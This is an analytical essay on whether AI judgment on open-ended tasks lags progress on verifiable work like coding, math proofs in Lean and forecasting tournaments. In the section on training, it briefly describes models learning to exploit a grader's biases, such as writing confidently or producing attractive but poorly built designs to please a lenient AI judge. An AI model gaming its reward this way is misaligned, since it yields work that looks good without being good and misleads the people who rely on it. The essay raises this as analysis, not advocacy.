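| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

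The calculation treats the designs as independent. Designs from the same model probably share the same faults, so METR learns less from 20 of them than it would from 20 independent tests.

How often people's designs are useful also matters. If METR would use only one in five of its own researchers' ideas, a set of ten would have an 11% chance of containing nothing useful. Professionals make many flawed evaluations, as METR's January revision of its own suite showed. If graders scored human designs alongside the models' designs without knowing which were which, METR could adjust for strict grading, as it did using human patches in its study of code review.

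A trend is harder to establish than a level. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" give the order of two points but not the distance between them, so any growth curve would fit. They also aren't measured in task length, as METR's results are. To calculate a time horizon for evaluation design, METR would need design tasks of many lengths, from perhaps an hour to several weeks.

Some invented figures illustrate how large such a test would have to be. Suppose that a year ago 20% of a model's designs met the bar. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as it does for METR's coding tasks, it would grow tenfold in a year, which at METR's average slope would raise the share to about 65%. If the horizon for judgment instead doubled every 8 to 11 months, as Redwood Research's guess about pretraining would imply, the share would be between 33% and 38%. With ten designs from each year, the standard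 error of the measured change is about 20 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two rates reliably. With 50 from each year, it falls to about 9 points, which would usually be enough. If three experts each spent an hour on every design, grading all 100 would take 300 hours.

The experts' standards would also have to stay the same. An expert who has spent a year reading AI-written proposals may have become more demanding or got used to them. METR could check for this by having its staff grade old and new designs together without knowing which is which. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

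### Scoring an argument

Philosophical arguments are an unusually pure test of judgment, because no program can check them and no later event will settle them. For example, someone might argue that it is wrong to punish people for what they couldn't avoid, that the laws of physics fix everything people do, and that all punishment is therefore wrong. A good grader would notice that "couldn't avoid" changes its meaning. In the first step it suggests someone who was pushed, but in the second it also covers someone who planned a robbery for months. The grader must then decide how much this weakens the argument, since some philosophers think the argument still works.

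METR had used a test of this kind on at least two models before the November update. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings, and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Later in September, METR (2026) also used LMCA as one of five tasks to test Opus 5.5. The philosophical test in the November update probably uses LMCA or something very similar.

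These tests were a small part of METR's evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. That imbalance is typical. Researchers can easily rerun an automatic benchmark on every new model, so they have much longer records of checkable skills than of judgment.

If a test measures agreement with expert ratings, people and models face the same noisy standard, so disagreement among experts doesn't by itself explain why models did worse than people. It doesn't make human performance a ceiling either. Suppose two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.6, and each rating mixes the argument's real quality with that expert's own quirks. A grader who saw only the real quality would have a correlation of 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with either expert, so a model could in principle agree with each expert more closely than the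 experts agree with each other.

But the human graders could look better than they are if they trained in the same tradition as the raters, because they would agree with the raters partly out of shared taste rather than because of quality. A model trained on the work of philosophers of every school might lose points for disagreeing. Using raters from several traditions would show how much this matters.

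This test is, in one respect, better evidence than evaluation design about the sceptical reader's claim about an hour of thinking. A good evaluation may take a person days or weeks to design, so a model that fails to design one could still be capable of an hour's judgment. Reading and scoring a short argument usually takes minutes. The best models therefore seem to do worse than people on some judgments that take people minutes, although their 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. But a model that is slightly worse than expert graders can still be a useful critic, and we can't infer how much worse the models are from the fact that they do worse.

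### Why training favours checkable work

According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Reinforcement learning depends on differences in score. One common version compares a group of attempts at the same problem and strengthens whatever led to above-average scores. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, about 15% of groups will contain at least one success, but if the model never succeeds, no group will. A reward given only for evaluations that METR would use would therefore teach current models almost nothing. They could learn from a finer score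 that rewarded a borderline design more than a poor one, but someone would have to assign those scores.

Grading by experts takes a lot of time. A set of 15,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, requires 240,000 grades. A program that needs one second per grade would finish in under three days. Experts who spent half an hour on each would need 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work for one person.

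Experts also make mistakes. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on a quarter of attempts, at random. The average difference in score between good and bad attempts is then half what it should be, and training needs about four times as many attempts to detect the difference equally well. More attempts won't help if the mistakes are all in the same direction. For example, if a grader is impressed by confident writing, training will teach the model to write confidently.

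Developers can get around the cost by training a second model to imitate expert graders and using its scores as the reward, but the second model then needs good judgment. METR's philosophical test is relevant here because a model that scored arguments as well as people do could supply the missing grades, at least for arguments. A grader with worse judgment than people would pass its blind spots on to the model being trained. For example, a model trained to please the lenient AI judge from the freelance projects would probably have learned to make attractive pictures of badly built bathrooms.

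Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the general explanation. Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. A program scores that benchmark too, so being easy to check isn't enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working without tools, but it also had too little data from before reasoning models to detect a change reliably.

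METR's own staff saw models' evaluation designs get better within a year, so models' improvement isn't limited to tasks that a program can grade. There are at least two possible explanations. Training on code and mathematics may teach habits that help with judgment, such as looking for counterexamples and fixing bad assumptions. Or the models may have improved mostly at the parts of evaluation design that a program could check, such as writing a scoring script that runs and instructions that match it. In the second case, the designs would keep getting tidier without getting much better at measuring the right thing, and progress would slow somewhere above the bar. METR's researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by scoring the choice of what to measure separately from how well the evaluation is built.

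### A growing chasm or a delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology. But they object that most attempts to measure how close AI is to automating AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, which is where AI has improved fastest.

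Their own evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks. In its first results, frontier agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. This is good evidence that a chasm exists, but showing that it is growing would require results from at least two dates. A research paper also takes people months, so a rejection is weak evidence about whether the agent could do an hour of good thinking along the way.

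Models have become better at designing evaluations, but METR's results don't show whether they are improving as fast at this as at coding. Their horizon on coding tasks grew roughly tenfold over the same year, and nobody has measured how much their horizon for evaluation design grew. If it grew less, the gap in task length widened. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's move towards more creative evaluations was welcome, that it was no surprise that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed.

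The opposing view is that judgment will follow coding after some delay. The best evidence for it is that evaluation designs went from clearly below METR's bar to about level with it in a year. If models also became good enough to replace the experts who grade arguments and plans, companies could train on judgment almost as cheaply as they now train on code, and progress might speed up suddenly after years of lagging. On this view, a growing gap today would be a poor guide to the gap in two years.

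Some people expect recursive self-improvement (RSI), where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, to arrive without a long delay. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that nothing is clearly preventing faster progress. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI perhaps less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. Poor judgment about research is an obvious candidate. METR measured the speedup at Anthropic on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, so it could continue for some time before a shortage of judgment affected the results.

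In June, METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models and better supporting software. If reviewers start to accept some of the papers while coding horizons keep doubling at their present rate, we will be able to estimate how long the delay is.

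## Mathematical proof and forecasting

In the autumn of 2026, METR's researchers found no use for AI-designed evaluations, but AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and caught up with professional forecasters. These two achievements are the best evidence for the view that models can already do much more than an hour's worth of thinking.

OpenAI released the largest batch of proofs on October 6, with 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it had not yet made public. OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

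### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which states roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation would be enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced*, 2026).

Suppose a hospital must give each nurse one of 100 shifts, and all its rules are like "Ben works three shifts after Ana", counting round from the last shift to the first. Once Ana has a shift, the rule leaves only one for Ben, which is why such problems are called unique. If some rota satisfies every rule, the hospital can easily find it by trying each of the 100 shifts for Ana and following the rules from nurse to nurse. But this method stops working when even a few rules conflict, because nobody knows which ones to ignore.

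In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough possible shifts, it is NP-hard to make even a crude distinction between sets of rules where 99% can hold together and sets where only 1% can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a problem known to be hard into it, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. Here the translation needs a code that encodes each possible answer as a long, redundant string of symbols, and a way to spot-check the string. Each check can compare only two symbols, and one symbol must determine the other. Strings that encode a real answer must pass nearly every check, and strings that are nothing like such an encoding must fail nearly every check.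 A noise test is a check that compares the symbol at one position with the symbol at a slightly altered position.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. In messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*, Moshkovitz wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The proof doesn't use the long code or the short code, both of which researchers already knew about.

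Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on related problems. He and two doctoral students had recently proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, also by building a new code. Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11, and his team posted its unpolished 95-page manuscript three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026). So people were getting close, and the model had two decades of published partial results to build on, but it still found something that leading experts had spent years looking for.

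### How long the model worked, and with what help

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Reading that much text aloud would take a person two to 42 working weeks. The text isn't necessarily one long line of thought, since some of it may have come from parallel attempts. The average also doesn't show how much computing any single proof took.

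Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders can't see whether the prompts for most of the proofs contained useful hints.

METR would base the task's length on successful human attempts rather than the three hours of computing, but in 24 years nobody had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The model's success rate can be compared with METR's results instead. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. A model with a 40-hour time horizon and the average slope on METR's suite would have a 6% chance on tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work. Experts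 have spent far more time than that on many of these problems. The comparison is loose because OpenAI chose the problems and its internal model may be stronger than any that METR has measured. Still, the model probably did better at proofs than its results on software tasks would suggest.

These proofs show that models can reason at length. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 14% chance of completing a 2,000-step proof without a mistake. To produce hundreds of long proofs, a model must either be much more accurate than that or find and repair most of its own errors.

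A more famous proof involved more human help. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Alpöge steered the search, first in an easier setting and then in one where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence that a model can choose its own direction.

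### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI's Unique Games proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Somebody first writes the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. The proof follows, broken into small steps. A program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the proof has already established. The proof either compiles or it doesn't, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI released an earlier set of proofs.

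People can therefore trust a proof they don't understand. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper accompanied it. Even so, the Lean community announced the next day that it had "full confidence" that the proof was correct, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

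People do have to read the statement of the theorem. One of OpenAI's October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Its paper is 199 pages long, but the statement takes only nine lines of Lean. A mistake in those lines can make the certificate worthless. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody typed "whole numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a trivial proof.

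Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published.

Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. On October 7, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

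Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, were found to be faulty. That rate is low, but it includes only the faults that came to light within a few days. The model wrote three papers that relied on a wrong sign and did not detect the error. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, but an exact standard protects against such mistakes only when somebody applies it. There is no equivalent check for a comparable mistake in a business plan.

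### From proofs to vaguer questions

Scholl's remark that famous problems are unusually easy to state precisely applies to all of these results. Aaronson likewise wrote that everyone in mathematics and theoretical computer science who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position as Moshkovitz.

The Unique Games manuscript shows how different the two kinds of standard can be. Its proof passed Lean's check, but Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. Moshkovitz had to ask GPT-6 Astra to piece together the basic properties of the noise test from claims scattered throughout the paper. The project maintainers who rejected working patches had a similar complaint.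 OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, so the poor writing may partly reflect a lack of effort.

An exact standard also makes a low success rate acceptable. The model produced nothing publishable on about nine-tenths of the problems, but that mattered little because failed proofs can be identified and discarded. Suppose it had written 4,000 business plans instead, and 372 were good. An expert who needed an hour to assess each plan would take about two years of full-time work to find the good ones, and would still misjudge some.

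These proofs still required judgment, though. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps to prove the result. The model had to choose which code to build and which true statements were worth proving. Experts hadn't expected some of the results or methods. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed the Unitary Synthesis Problem, a question about quantum computing, in 2007, and the answer in OpenAI's release is the opposite of what most people in the field had predicted. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős's in geometry, using key ingredients that OpenAI said came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics.

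I think this is evidence of good research judgment, but in work that provides a lot of feedback. A model that picks a bad route to a proof can discover within minutes that the argument doesn't work and try another, whereas a shop owner who expands into the wrong country may not find out for a year.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting is a test without that quick feedback. The questions are practical and nobody knows the answers yet, so a forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence and commit to a number. Forecasting is therefore a judgment task, but its outcome is unusually clear.

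The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that typically give a model recent news and ask it for a probability. Hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions each season, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file to go public by a certain date.

A forecaster's score means little by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. Forecasters therefore have to be compared with each other on the same questions. For a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead over the bots in points is:

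lead = 100 × (ln p − ln q)

Here p is the probability the professionals gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability the bots gave to it. Suppose the professionals think an event is 80% likely and the bots think 60%. If it happens, the professionals gain 29 points on the bots. If it doesn't, they lose 69, because they gave that outcome only a 20% chance and the bots gave it 40%. If the true chance was 70%, the two sides would finish almost level over many such questions, so a tie doesn't mean they gave the same forecasts.

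*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. A 20-point gap typically means that when the bots give 50% to what happens, the professionals give it 61%, while a 0.26-point gap means they give it 50.1%.

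A tie doesn't rule out a modest difference. The professionals answer only about a hundred questions in a season. If I assume that the lead on individual questions has a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Picking the ten best bots may also favour the bots slightly, if some did well by luck on the same questions. But neither problem could plausibly hide a gap of 20 points.

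### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament for people. Bots can enter but can't win prizes, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*.

Earlier results in the Cup, which come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, depend a lot on who is in the comparison:

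| Cup | Bot's rank among all entrants | Rank among those who answered most questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The last column includes only forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. In summer 2025 the bot finished in the top 7% overall but below most of the people who took part fully. Bots can keep answering questions throughout a tournament, which helps when many people answer only a few. That advantage can't explain the September result, because the two winners also finished ahead of the people who took part fully. The jump from 33rd place to first exaggerates how fast models improved, because the spring bot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then an older model.

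### Copying the market

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives a similar result, with a complication. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025 the superforecasters' Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities, was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a 72% probability would score about the same as the superforecasters, and one who always gave it 68% would score about the same as GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up.

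Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objected to how this works on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that repeated the price would therefore have been at least as hard to beat as either. On those questions, parity may show only that people and AI have both learned to stay close to the market price, which requires little thought about the event.

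### How many minutes a forecast is worth

Metaculus scores forecasts without regard to how long they took, so we can't infer a task length from the tie with the professionals. A careful forecast could take ten minutes or a whole day, and the tie means something quite different in each case.

Even if every professional recorded their time, it wouldn't be obvious which hours to count. Suppose each of the ten spends 20 minutes on a question. Together they have spent more than three hours on it, and their combined forecast is better than most of them could produce alone. But Kwa's definition counts serial labour, and they worked in parallel, so the bots have matched 20 minutes of human work. A score for one professional who spent a measured hour on each question would be much better evidence about the hour of thinking.

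Still, the tie is a problem for the view that judgment falls ever further behind. In forecasting, a large gap closed within about a year, while models were still doing worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that forecasting leaves a record of outcomes. Metaculus has many old questions with known outcomes, and developers can test their bots on them, or train a model on events that took place after its training data ends. Nobody has a comparable record of which evaluation designs turned out to be useful. If this is the reason, models should catch up next on judgments with thousands of clear outcomes, such as which loans people will repay, and more slowly on choices that each person or company makes only once.

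### Before and after the forecast

Tournament forecasters also have less to work out, because somebody at Metaculus has already chosen the question and written down exactly what will count as a yes. A shop owner wondering whether to sell abroad has to do this alone. To reach a usable question, such as whether a French version of the shop would get 500 orders in its first year, the owner has to think of France, settle on 500 and decide that orders matter more than profit or returns. If the owner then decides against France, there will be no result to check the forecast against.

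Somebody also has to act on the forecast. Suppose opening in France would cost a shop $10,000 and bring in $40,000 if it reached 500 orders, and nothing otherwise. Opening is worth trying if the chance of success is above 25%, so a bot's forecast of 40% and a professional's forecast of 50% lead to the same decision. A better forecast won't help if the costs are wrong. Neither forecast would show that the shop is losing its regular customers at home, and that the $10,000 might be better spent on finding out why.
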